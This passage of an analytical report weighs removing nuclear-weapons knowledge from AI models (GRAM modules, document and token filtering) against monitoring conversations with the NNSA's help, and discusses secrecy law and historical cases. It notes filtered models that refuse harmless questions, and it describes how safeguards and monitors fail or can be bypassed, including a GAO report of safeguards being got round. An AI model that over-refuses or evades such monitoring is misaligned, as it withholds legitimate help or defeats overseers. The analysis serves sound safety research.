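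The study's averages look better than the nuclear result because they include Lisp. Across combinations of modules, GRAM scored 0.54 on removed subjects and data filtering scored 0.53. In the combination shown in the table, the three removed subjects average 0.49, but without Lisp the average is about 0.7. A programming language has its own symbols and grammar, which probably makes it much easier to separate than a branch of physics.

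The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only virology. GRAM's average score on the other three subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and data filtering gave almost the same result at each size. General performance held up. They attribute the fall to larger models learning more facts that appear only in specialised text, while a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text. If Lisp again scored close to zero in the largest model, nuclear physics and cybersecurity still averaged about 0.6. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run.

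That trend is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large model without its nuclear module could therefore be better at nuclear physics than a small model with one, and an attacker would care about absolute performance.

GRAM's main economic advantage is that one training run produces many versions of a model. The researchers compared five versions, one with general knowledge only and four that each kept one sensitive subject. Filtering needed five training runs to make them and GRAM needed one, hence the five-fold saving. With four modules to switch on or off, the same run can produce sixteen versions. But a developer that wants only one model, with no nuclear knowledge for any user, saves nothing, because filtering would also need only one run.

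The experiment is also about physics, not weapons. It is some evidence that a developer can partly separate a whole field from the rest of a model's knowledge. Separating the small part of physics that matters for weapons would be harder, because it shares most of its vocabulary and mathematics with the rest of physics.

### When nobody can label the sensitive texts

The most useful result for removing nuclear weapons knowledge may be the one on data with missing labels, because a filter can delete only what someone has recognised as dangerous. A company can hire biology experts who know which papers are worrying, but in the nuclear field the government knows which facts are secret and most outsiders do not. Officials could not simply hand over a list of public documents that contain secrets, because the list would confirm which documents are genuine and so would itself be sensitive.

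Roland and colleagues simulated this problem by hiding half the labels. The filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned from it. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and let them all learn from it. The filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and the GRAM model 0.60. In the scaling runs, where every text had a label, filtered models of the same size (400 million weights) had scored about 0.50. Losing half the labels undid most of the filter's effect but weakened GRAM much less.

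The researchers think this happens because a module specialises early. Once the nuclear module has learned nuclear physics from the labelled papers, it responds more strongly than the rest of the model to similar papers, so it also absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for an earlier version of the method. When some of the labels were wrong, that version outperformed filtering at removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

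A removable nuclear module could matter a great deal if the training data included a leaked document that nobody at the AI company recognised as secret. A filter would let the document through, but the module might still absorb its contents because they resemble the open literature. Deleting the module would then remove that knowledge.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiment hid labels at random, but in practice the texts missing labels would tend to be the most sensitive, which may also be the most unusual. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future research. Second, a module can catch unrecognised secrets only if it covers a broad subject. A module for all of nuclear physics would catch more of them than a narrow one for weapons, but deleting it would also remove much more useful knowledge.

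### The cost to nuclear science and policy

That loss is the main objection to removal. Reactor engineers model chain reactions. Safeguards inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so they have to know what a weapons programme looks like. Arms control negotiators need to understand what they are limiting, and teachers need to explain the physics and the history. Radiotherapy and emergency response have similar needs. Ronchetti (2026) notes in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that reactor modelling, medical isotope production and simulations of how neutrons travel all share theoretical foundations with enrichment and weapons physics.

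A crude filter for nuclear weapons could also delete policy documents. It would probably remove the Congressional Research Service's public report for legislators on Iran, which discusses enrichment levels and how long weaponisation might take.

Broad tests can easily miss this kind of damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection of a million documents includes 100 that would help a bomb-maker and 2,500 harmless ones on nuclear engineering and policy. A filter removes 90 of the dangerous documents and wrongly deletes 1,000 harmless ones, nearly all of them about nuclear topics. The model loses about 40 percent of the harmless nuclear material but only about 0.1 percent of its training text, so its average score on a general test would hardly change. Anthropic's tests of harmless capabilities could have missed damage like this.

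The model might also give bad answers about the subject that was removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some of the filtered models' answers to health questions made no sense, and others were fluent but false. A student who asked a model without nuclear knowledge about reactor safety might get a confident but wrong answer and not notice.

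Their research also offers a way to reduce the damage by filtering individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. To find those tokens, they used an interpretability tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as references to medicine, and marked the words that strongly activated several medical features. They used those labels to train a small classifier that could process the full training set with little compute. In one version, the model could still read the medical words as context but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced the words with a blank marker.

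For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to biology knowledge than filtering documents, and it could also remove more medical knowledge. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30. These ratios are not directly comparable with GRAM's because the two teams calculated them differently. But the effect of token filtering was probably so large partly because Rathi and Radford searched the general web text for medical content, while GRAM's labels covered only separate collections of specialised papers.

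Applied to nuclear text, this method could keep a long paper on reactor design and drop a few sensitive sentences. But somebody would still have to decide which sentences are sensitive, and words that reveal something secret are much harder to find than medical words. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter if the developer sets it to delete more, but that would again make the model less useful to legitimate users.

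They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After being trained to refuse, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as an ordinary model and still answered other questions normally. Models whose data had whole documents removed did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. If the same is true of nuclear subjects, a filtered model might recognise that a question is nuclear but not whether it is about a power station or a bomb, so it would have to refuse both or answer both.

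Supporters of removal can also reply that developers could give the knowledge back to people who need it. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could serve a restricted model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users. Filtering requires training a second model for the approved users, while a developer using GRAM just leaves the nuclear module in place. With every module on, the model in the table scored 0.96 on nuclear physics, almost as well as an ordinary model, though its score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The researchers could also turn a module partly on, which gave the model part of the knowledge.

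This would work best for a small group with an obvious need, such as the staff of a national laboratory. It would be harder to justify for a large and varied group. If the module contained all of nuclear physics, every physics student would need approval to use it, and with so many people approved, an attacker could probably get approval too. A narrower module would avoid this, but only if someone could label the weapons-related text and the knowledge can be separated at all. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous knowledge might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The company is not sure it will ever use GRAM in its own products.

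The argument from irreversibility is about models that people download, but a module is easiest to restore on a developer's own servers. A developer could release the weights without the nuclear module and offer the complete model online to approved users. That might suit a university, but a safeguards inspector who handles a government's confidential data may not be allowed to send it to an AI company, and would need a private copy of the complete model. Each private copy is another set of weights containing the nuclear module that someone could steal.

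## The case for monitoring conversations with government help

A developer can leave nuclear knowledge in the model and monitor how people use it, which avoids having to decide what to delete and whom to give it back to. Only governments know which details about nuclear weapons matter, so government experts would test models in classified settings, and developers would use their findings to spot suspicious conversations.

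The main example is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic also does research on filtering, so it evidently doesn't think monitoring makes removal pointless. But monitoring and removal compete for the few experts who can judge what is sensitive.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights. Fable, which is open to the public, has extra output safeguards in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. A developer could likewise relax some safeguards for vetted reactor engineers.

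Monitoring can also show who is asking about these weapons. Someone who gets a useless answer from a filtered model can look elsewhere without being noticed. But if a monitor flags the conversation, the developer can close the account and, in a serious case, alert the authorities. That could matter most for the rare group that already has fissile material, since the police may not know the group exists.

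### Testing models against real secrets

A model can give a confident but wrong answer about weapons, and most people cannot check it. A government expert with the right clearance can compare the answer with the classified facts. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how companies without access to classified information struggle to work out how an attack might happen, design tests for it and decide how much risk is too much. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

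In October 2024 President Biden gave the Department of Energy responsibility for testing AI models for nuclear risk. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), he asked the US AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary, unclassified testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but explicitly left out nuclear risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, was to develop facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including some tests that use Restricted Data. According to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the NNSA would lead this work for the whole US government and cover radiological risk too.

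The memorandum called for testing models in their ordinary form and, where appropriate, after retraining that might make them more capable. It also called for a secure way to bring open-weight models into the facilities. Classified testing could therefore help supporters of removal as well. Before releasing a model, a developer could find out whether it contained dangerous knowledge and whether retraining revealed more. Government experts could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one to measure the filter's effect. A test that found nothing dangerous would still be open to Khlaaf's criticism that it cannot show whether the same questions would reveal secrets in a model that had learned them.

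Outsiders learn little from this testing. The memorandum required the department to send the president a summary at least once a year but did not require it to publish one. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 has long sections on chemical and biological weapons and none on nuclear weapons. Anyone judging whether removal is worthwhile may therefore be unable to see the most relevant evidence.

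Government testing has continued to grow, but some of the newest work is on other risks. An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) began in 2024 with radiological and nuclear security among its subjects, according to the Department of Commerce. It was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But an executive order in June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The National Security Agency has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

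### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The partnership began in April 2024, before the memorandum. The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). For a year, the agency's staff did red teaming, which means trying to get dangerous answers out of a model to find its weaknesses.

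The NNSA then used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter.

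The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier with synthetic prompts, which are invented messages that imitate real ones. Anthropic generated both harmful and harmless prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

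Anthropic announced the result in August 2025, when the classifier was already running on part of Claude's traffic. The company called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards.

### What the test figures show

In the preliminary test, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

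The three figures make it possible to work out roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then

0.948 × *h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

*h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 220 of the 300 test prompts (73 percent) were therefore harmful, and only about 80 were harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *r* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of the 80 is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3.7 percent. The perfect score therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out rates above 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

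A rate of 3.7 percent would mean about 3,700 false flags per 100,000 harmless conversations, though the test results are also consistent with a far lower number, or even zero. The calculation is more useful for conversations that already touch on nuclear subjects, because a classifier for nuclear weapons would rarely flag a chat about gardening.

False flags matter because real attackers are rare. Suppose ten harmful conversations are mixed in with those 100,000. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At the highest false-positive rate consistent with the test, reviewers would also see nearly 400 false flags for each real one. At a rate of 0.1 percent, they would see about ten for each real one, which a small team could handle.

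If monitoring stopped 94.8 percent of attackers, it would leave removal little to do on a developer's own servers. In the first invented example of a nuclear bomb, removal saved half a life per attempt. With such a monitor already in place, it would save only 0.026 of a life, or one life in about 38 attempts. But a flag doesn't necessarily stop anyone, and in 2025 the classifier was checking only a percentage of conversations, which Anthropic did not disclose. If it checked a fifth of them, it would catch about 19 percent of harmful conversations, and removal would still save about 0.4 of a life per attempt. (An attacker who had many conversations would be more likely to turn up in the sample.)

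### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic soon found that the synthetic prompts behind those calculations were not a fair sample of what people really ask. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons back in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real conversations were somewhere in between.

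Another of Anthropic's tools corrected these mistakes by summarising groups of flagged conversations and reviewing them together, which gave enough context to show that people were discussing the news. This suggests that a developer can tolerate a fairly high false-positive rate in the classifier if a second check removes most of the errors. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier had wrongly flagged, so it is hard to judge how heavily the system relied on the second check.

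In real use, the classifier also caught some harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers were not trying to match the NNSA's examples. But their prompts were deliberately worrying, and a real attacker might be more careful.

Nobody knows what share of harmful conversations the classifier misses in real use. To measure it, Anthropic would have to find the ones the classifier failed to flag, perhaps by having people read a random sample. If one in ten thousand conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find a hundred harmful ones. The 94.8 percent figure, which comes from prompts Anthropic already knew were harmful, is therefore likely to remain the main public evidence on detection.

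### Describing a secret to a filter

Building a filter for training data or conversations requires a description of what it should catch, and a more precise description usually makes a better filter. For nuclear weapons, however, a precise description may itself be secret, because it would show which of the many things written about weapons are important or correct.

Using examples instead of a description does not solve this. A classifier trained on classified documents would store some of their contents in its weights, so the government might have to classify those weights too. A company could then not run the classifier on ordinary servers. A filter's decisions can also reveal which subjects officials worry about.

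The NNSA responded by describing the danger in terms general enough to share. This approach probably suits monitoring better than removal. A person in a conversation is trying to achieve something, and an expert may be able to list the signs of a dangerous aim without saying which technical answers are right. A scientific paper gives no such signs, so somebody has to judge the facts it contains before deciding whether to delete it from the training data, and those judgments are harder to describe without revealing secrets.

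The list may also leave out some of what the NNSA knows. Anthropic based its test prompts on examples the agency was able to share, so the 94.8 percent detection rate measures how well the classifier recognises the kinds of danger in those examples, not how much of the real danger they cover. Only people with access to the classified information could measure how much is missing, for instance by writing secret test prompts and running a copy of the classifier inside a government facility.

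A developer that draws the boundary widely can work from a vaguer description. For removal, this means deleting a whole field along with the dangerous part, as with GRAM's nuclear physics module, which worked much better than a filter when half the labels were missing. A wide boundary does less damage in monitoring, because if a classifier wrongly flags a student's question, someone can review the conversation and let the student carry on. The model never learns from a textbook that a filter wrongly deletes, and the developer may not notice.

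Even a government might find it hard to separate dangerous nuclear knowledge from the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's update draws on 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts, who concentrated on the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. It concludes that knowledge which is harmful in itself is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry, because so many of the risks involve getting past a site's security. A classifier that flags only questions about weapons could miss a dangerous conversation about site security. A data filter could have the same gap, but experts can add a new indicator to a classifier within days, while a new data filter has to wait for the next training run.

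The forum's update mentions both classifiers and removing information from models as possible safeguards, without choosing between them. It also suggests that the nuclear industry limit the sensitive information it makes public. That would help against every model trained afterwards, including those whose developers neither filter nor monitor.

### Where monitoring falls short

Monitoring cannot cover conversations with an open-weight model, so the benefit of removing the knowledge from one is half a life per attempt, as calculated without monitoring, rather than 0.026 of a life.

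Output safeguards also fail on models that developers do control. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports that it got round the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in tests that did not involve nuclear weapons. These failures suggest that a monitor may perform worse against a determined person than in a developer's own tests, though they don't show that the nuclear classifier would fail.

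A monitor also protects only the services that use it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt Anthropic's tool. Anthropic also promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported in August 2025. The forum's update five months later lists classifiers as an option but doesn't mention any other company using this one. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to help members agree on threats, tests and safeguards. Developers can have some protection without copying Anthropic's classifier, and OpenAI has its own safeguards against dangerous questions about weapons. But unless other services also benefit from the NNSA's knowledge, an attacker can avoid the best monitor by using a different model.

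The arrangement depends on good relations between a company and a government, which can change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic described its close work with the Department of Energy in a risk report. That same month, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The dispute was about military use of Claude, not the classifier. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that an NNSA spokesperson nevertheless said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

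Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, since it already has the list of indicators. But it would have more trouble updating the list or finding out whether a new model could work out secret information. Removal also needs expert help, but mostly before training. If the partnership ended after training, the model would still lack whatever the filter had caught.

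## How much weapons information is public

Khlaaf's argument from secrecy works only if the important facts about nuclear weapons have stayed out of the text that models learn from. The US government does not assume that they have. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) acknowledges that published work "may contain information that is still classified". It is harder to find out how much classified information has been published and how useful it would be to someone building a weapon.

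### What the law makes secret

Most US government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret until officials release it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data to include "all data" on the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material, and Congress added weapon design in 1954. Officials have long taken "all data" to mean that such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. They call this doctrine "born classified", though lawyers often call it "born secret".

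The doctrine applies to private citizens too. If someone scribbles a weapon design on a napkin, the government could in theory claim a legal right to the napkin, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001).

The US government has never tried to keep the whole subject secret. It published a fairly detailed report on the wartime bomb project soon after the war, and by March 1946 it had a guide to what else officials could release. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials must keep reviewing Restricted Data and declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk". The Department of Energy reviewed its whole secrecy policy in the 1990s. By then, according to the department's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997), Restricted Data covered only a relatively small number of areas.

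Most of what remains secret is detail. Officials may leave general knowledge about a material or process unclassified but keep secret how a particular weapon uses it. The 2018 rule follows the same pattern in its starting assumptions, though officials can depart from them in individual cases:

| Usually unclassified | Usually Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| Basic science, including physics, chemistry and engineering | Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives |
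| General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components in production |
| Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need |
| General effects of nuclear weapons | Deployments and capabilities of particular weapons |

This division is deliberate. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997), from another group in the same review, describes classifying everything that might help a weapons programme as impractical and too great a burden on a free society. It proposes a "keystone approach", in which officials protect only the minimum of key information. Some information useful to a weapons programme is therefore public, and a model can learn it even if no secret has ever leaked. According to the report, Iraq's clandestine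 weapons programme relied in part on a technology for producing nuclear material that the United States had declassified many years earlier.

The boundary between classified and unclassified information also changes over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* reports that the Department of Energy released some historical information about uranium enrichment partly because an academic had researched the subject independently. But unclassified information is not always public. The department's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* restricts some unclassified information on security measures and facilities, as well as some weapons information that used to be Restricted Data.

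The weapons group in the 1990s review wanted to abolish the "born classified" doctrine, which it considered too rigid now that so much was public. It proposed requiring officials to justify each secret and limiting the system to information the government owned or controlled. The doctrine survived, but the 2018 rule softens it. Before classifying new information, an official has to consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

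### Secrets made of public facts

Under the 2018 rule, a statement can be classified even if every fact in it is public. Officials call this "classification by association", which occurs when two unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, reveal something classified.

Officials can also classify a large collection of unclassified items if the selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value, which they call classification by compilation. In most secret documents, officials can mark which paragraphs are secret, but they never do so in documents classified by compilation, presumably because no single paragraph reveals the secret.

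A data filter like O'Brien and colleagues' checks one document at a time, so it could correctly pass every document needed for a compilation that is secret only as a whole. To prevent a model from combining their contents, a developer would have to delete many harmless documents, perhaps most of those in a field. An output classifier can catch the combination more easily because it can check the answer in which the model puts the facts together.

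Nobody has selected or arranged a training set to explain weapons, so it is not a compilation in this sense. A large library holds many of the same facts, but its readers have to work out which ones matter and which are wrong. A capable model might do this for them.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, US analysts worried about how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, a concern they called the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs weapons for the US government, set out to test how far a country could get without access to secrets. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year.

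The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. The physicists could use published literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. They had to produce a credible design that would give a small country more influence abroad. They chose the harder of two types of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting, and finished after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 their design underwent a hypothetical test, without a real weapon.

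Whether the bomb would have worked as planned is disputed. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) pointed out that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures. The laboratory's reviewers also thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein suspected a yield of no more than a few kilotons, if the bomb worked at all. One of the physicists, however, remembered a senior colleague telling him that the result would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

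The documents published in 2025 partly answer Wellerstein's doubts. A 1967 State Department notice called the design "workable", and the laboratory told officials the experiment had succeeded. But the department has withheld most of the technical assessment, so outsiders cannot check how good the design was.

The experiment suggests that a model without secrets may still contain knowledge worth removing, because three physicists got that far with the public literature of the 1960s, which shows that public information has some value to a weapons designer. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary attacker. All three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had years to work and the use of a weapons laboratory's computers. A model might reduce the talent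 or time needed, and removing the knowledge could take away that help, but the experiment did not test how much the help would matter.

A country also needs more than a design on paper to build a weapon. The laboratory's report estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million in 1960s money and need several hundred staff. Frank also thought that even a stolen set of official blueprints would not give a country all the understanding it needed, because some of that knowledge is tacit.

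More than half a century later, the department still withholds the list of public works that the physicists consulted. Each work was unclassified, but the list would show a reader which ones had been useful. A developer that wanted to remove the same works from its training data would therefore have to guess which ones they were.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 a freelance writer, Howard Morland, tried something similar with the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a fusion reaction. He interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together what he had learned in an article for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government went to court to stop its publication.

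The government conceded that much of the information was already public. It argued, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This was in effect the argument for classification by association. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. Before an appeals court could rule on the injunction, another newspaper published the information, and the government dropped the case.

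Morland had no access to secret documents, so the case shows that a determined outsider could assemble information the government considered secret. It also shows that a court order can do little to contain that information once several people have it. An AI developer likewise has little control over an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

The case is evidence that secrecy can fail, but it does not show that a reader of the article could have built a hydrogen bomb. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment thought their own, simpler weapon was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. A builder would also have needed a working fission bomb and the material to make it.

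It also left the law unsettled. No higher court decided whether the government can keep private citizens from publishing Restricted Data they have worked out for themselves, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine. The judge's order does not bind other courts.

### The Iraqi documents

In 2006 the US government mistakenly published sensitive nuclear information when it put a large collection of captured Iraqi documents online so that the public could help examine them. In November, the New York Times reported that some of the documents described in detail Iraq's nuclear weapons research from before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts and arms control officials had complained that the material could help other countries, and the government took the site down after the newspaper asked about those complaints.

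The Nth Country physicists and Morland had to work out their designs, but nobody had to do that here, because the US government had itself published documents from a real weapons programme. A developer collecting web pages at the time would have had little reason to distrust an official US site. Of these examples, this one shows most clearly how sensitive text could enter a training set without anyone at an AI company noticing.

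But the publication of those documents is not evidence that any current model learned from them. The site closed years before developers began to train large language models, so a model could have learned from the documents only if copies later reached a training set. The documents' value to a bomb-maker is also uncertain. Iraq had the documents, the people who wrote them and the resources of a state, and had still not completed a weapon when the war interrupted its work.

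The episode also shows why US secrecy rules are an incomplete guide to what a training set might contain. Other countries have their own weapons programmes and secrets, and their documents may be in languages that a filter built for English handles badly. US law treats some information about foreign nuclear programmes as secret, but it cannot stop a foreign website from publishing it.

### Whether a model's answer could be secret

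The Atomic Energy Act applies no matter who produces the information, so a model might create Restricted Data by answering a question. There is a precedent for classifying information from outside the government. The Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) that parts of a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers were Restricted Data. An Australian company had been working on the method since 1992, and in 1996 an American company bought the rights to develop it further.

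At the time, Secrecy News reported that the government had not used this power over private information in more than twenty years. The newsletter later called the decision unique, then corrected this after current and former officials recalled other examples, including a private company's laser fusion technology in the early 1970s. It distinguished these cases from Morland's article because the government had already classified the information he wrote about, whereas the laser technologies were new inventions.

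The closest comparison for AI would be a model that designed something new, while a model that reconstructed an existing secret from public sources would be closer to what Morland did. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, think there is a high chance that the Act would apply to such a reconstruction, even if every source was public. They also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, after which the government classified his work. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the abilities of a physics student like Phillips, a level the leading models have since passed.

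They suggest that if anyone can retrieve secret nuclear information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be "born secret". If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can block such answers, perhaps only the answers would be. This gives developers a legal reason for removal regardless of how likely an attack is, because a company could face legal trouble just for releasing weights that contain Restricted Data.

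There are several objections to applying the Act so broadly. Under the 2018 rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and notify the public. That fits poorly with the idea that a chatbot's answer becomes secret before any official has seen it, although the procedure may be unnecessary if the answer only repeats an existing secret. The criminal penalties also require intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case set a low bar for this, and that a company's own warnings about nuclear risk could count against it.

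The companies in the laser case did not contest the decision, so no court reviewed the government's power. An AI developer with a valuable model might contest a similar decision, arguing that the First Amendment protects the model's answers or the publication of its weights. The law is not settled on either question.

The uncertainty also affects safety testing. If a company gets its own model to produce weapons information to measure the danger, the record of the test might contain Restricted Data. This is another reason to do such testing in government facilities. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use, since private conversations with officials may work only for a handful of large companies. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct secrets,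 and suggest that governments might focus on later steps towards a weapon.

### What training data contains

Developers collect most of their training text from the public web, along with books, research papers and computer code. None of the filtering studies or model reports described so far reports how many weapons-related nuclear documents a general training set contains. Roland and colleagues chose how much nuclear text to include, some of it from a Department of Energy repository, so their figures do not show how much a general training set would contain.

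The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that companies such as OpenAI and xAI may soon train copies of their models on classified military data in accredited data centres. When the article was published, models could read classified data but not be trained on it. The article's examples of training data are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapon designs, and company staff would need a security clearance to see the data. Even so, a developer could not claim that such a copy had never been trained on secrets, and would have to keep its weights separate from those of its public models.

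The boundary is less clear at the national laboratories, which do open research as well as weapons work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapons systems run on closed networks, but that AI training often takes place in less restricted settings, which raises concerns about theft by foreign hackers. A laboratory that trained a model on its unclassified research would also have to consider whether the documents together revealed something that none of them did alone.

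An audit could replace some of this guesswork, but a random sample would not be enough. If reviewers read a million documents at random from a training set of a billion and found nothing sensitive, they could be 95 percent confident that the set contained no more than about 3,000 sensitive documents, by the same calculation as for the classifier's false alarms. But even one good document might matter.

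Auditors would need a targeted search, followed by expert review of whatever it found. To estimate how much the search missed, they could add some known sensitive documents to the training set inside a secure facility and count how many of them it caught:

estimated number of sensitive documents = real ones found / share of planted ones found

If the search caught 40 real documents and 80 of 100 planted ones, the estimated total of real documents would be 40 / 0.8 = 50, so about ten would still be missing. This works only if the planted documents are about as hard to find as the real ones.

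To decide whether removal is worthwhile, the auditors would have to not only count the documents but also judge whether they were accurate, whether they contained anything missing from ordinary textbooks, and whether several that were harmless alone were sensitive together. They would then have to test what a model had learned from them, since a model may retain little of a page it saw only once.

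University researchers could do part of this work by measuring how much of a public dataset is about reactors, nuclear medicine, arms control or weapons history, and how much of each a proposed filter would delete. That would give a better estimate of how much the filter would hurt legitimate users. But an audit for secrets would need the Department of Energy's classification experts, because in the United States only the department can make the initial decision that new information is Restricted Data. Those experts would probably work with the NNSA and with a developer willing to share its training data.

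The public might learn very little about which published information is sensitive. The 2018 rule forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether published information is secret or accurate, because doing so could cause more damage than the original disclosure. If officials removed sensitive documents from a public dataset, anyone with an earlier copy could identify them by comparing the two versions. Officials could hide their choices by also deleting many harmless documents, but legitimate users would then lose even more material. A developer could clean a private training set more discreetly, because outsiders have no earlier version to compare.

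## Whether knowledge or material is the obstacle

Weapons information in a model is most dangerous when its user can get fissile material. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the difficulty of getting material when they explain why they give nuclear threats less attention. The evidence mostly supports this reasoning for terrorist groups and lone attackers. It supports it less well for states, because a state can make its own material, and doing so takes a great deal of knowledge and skill.

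### Why production is the main warning sign

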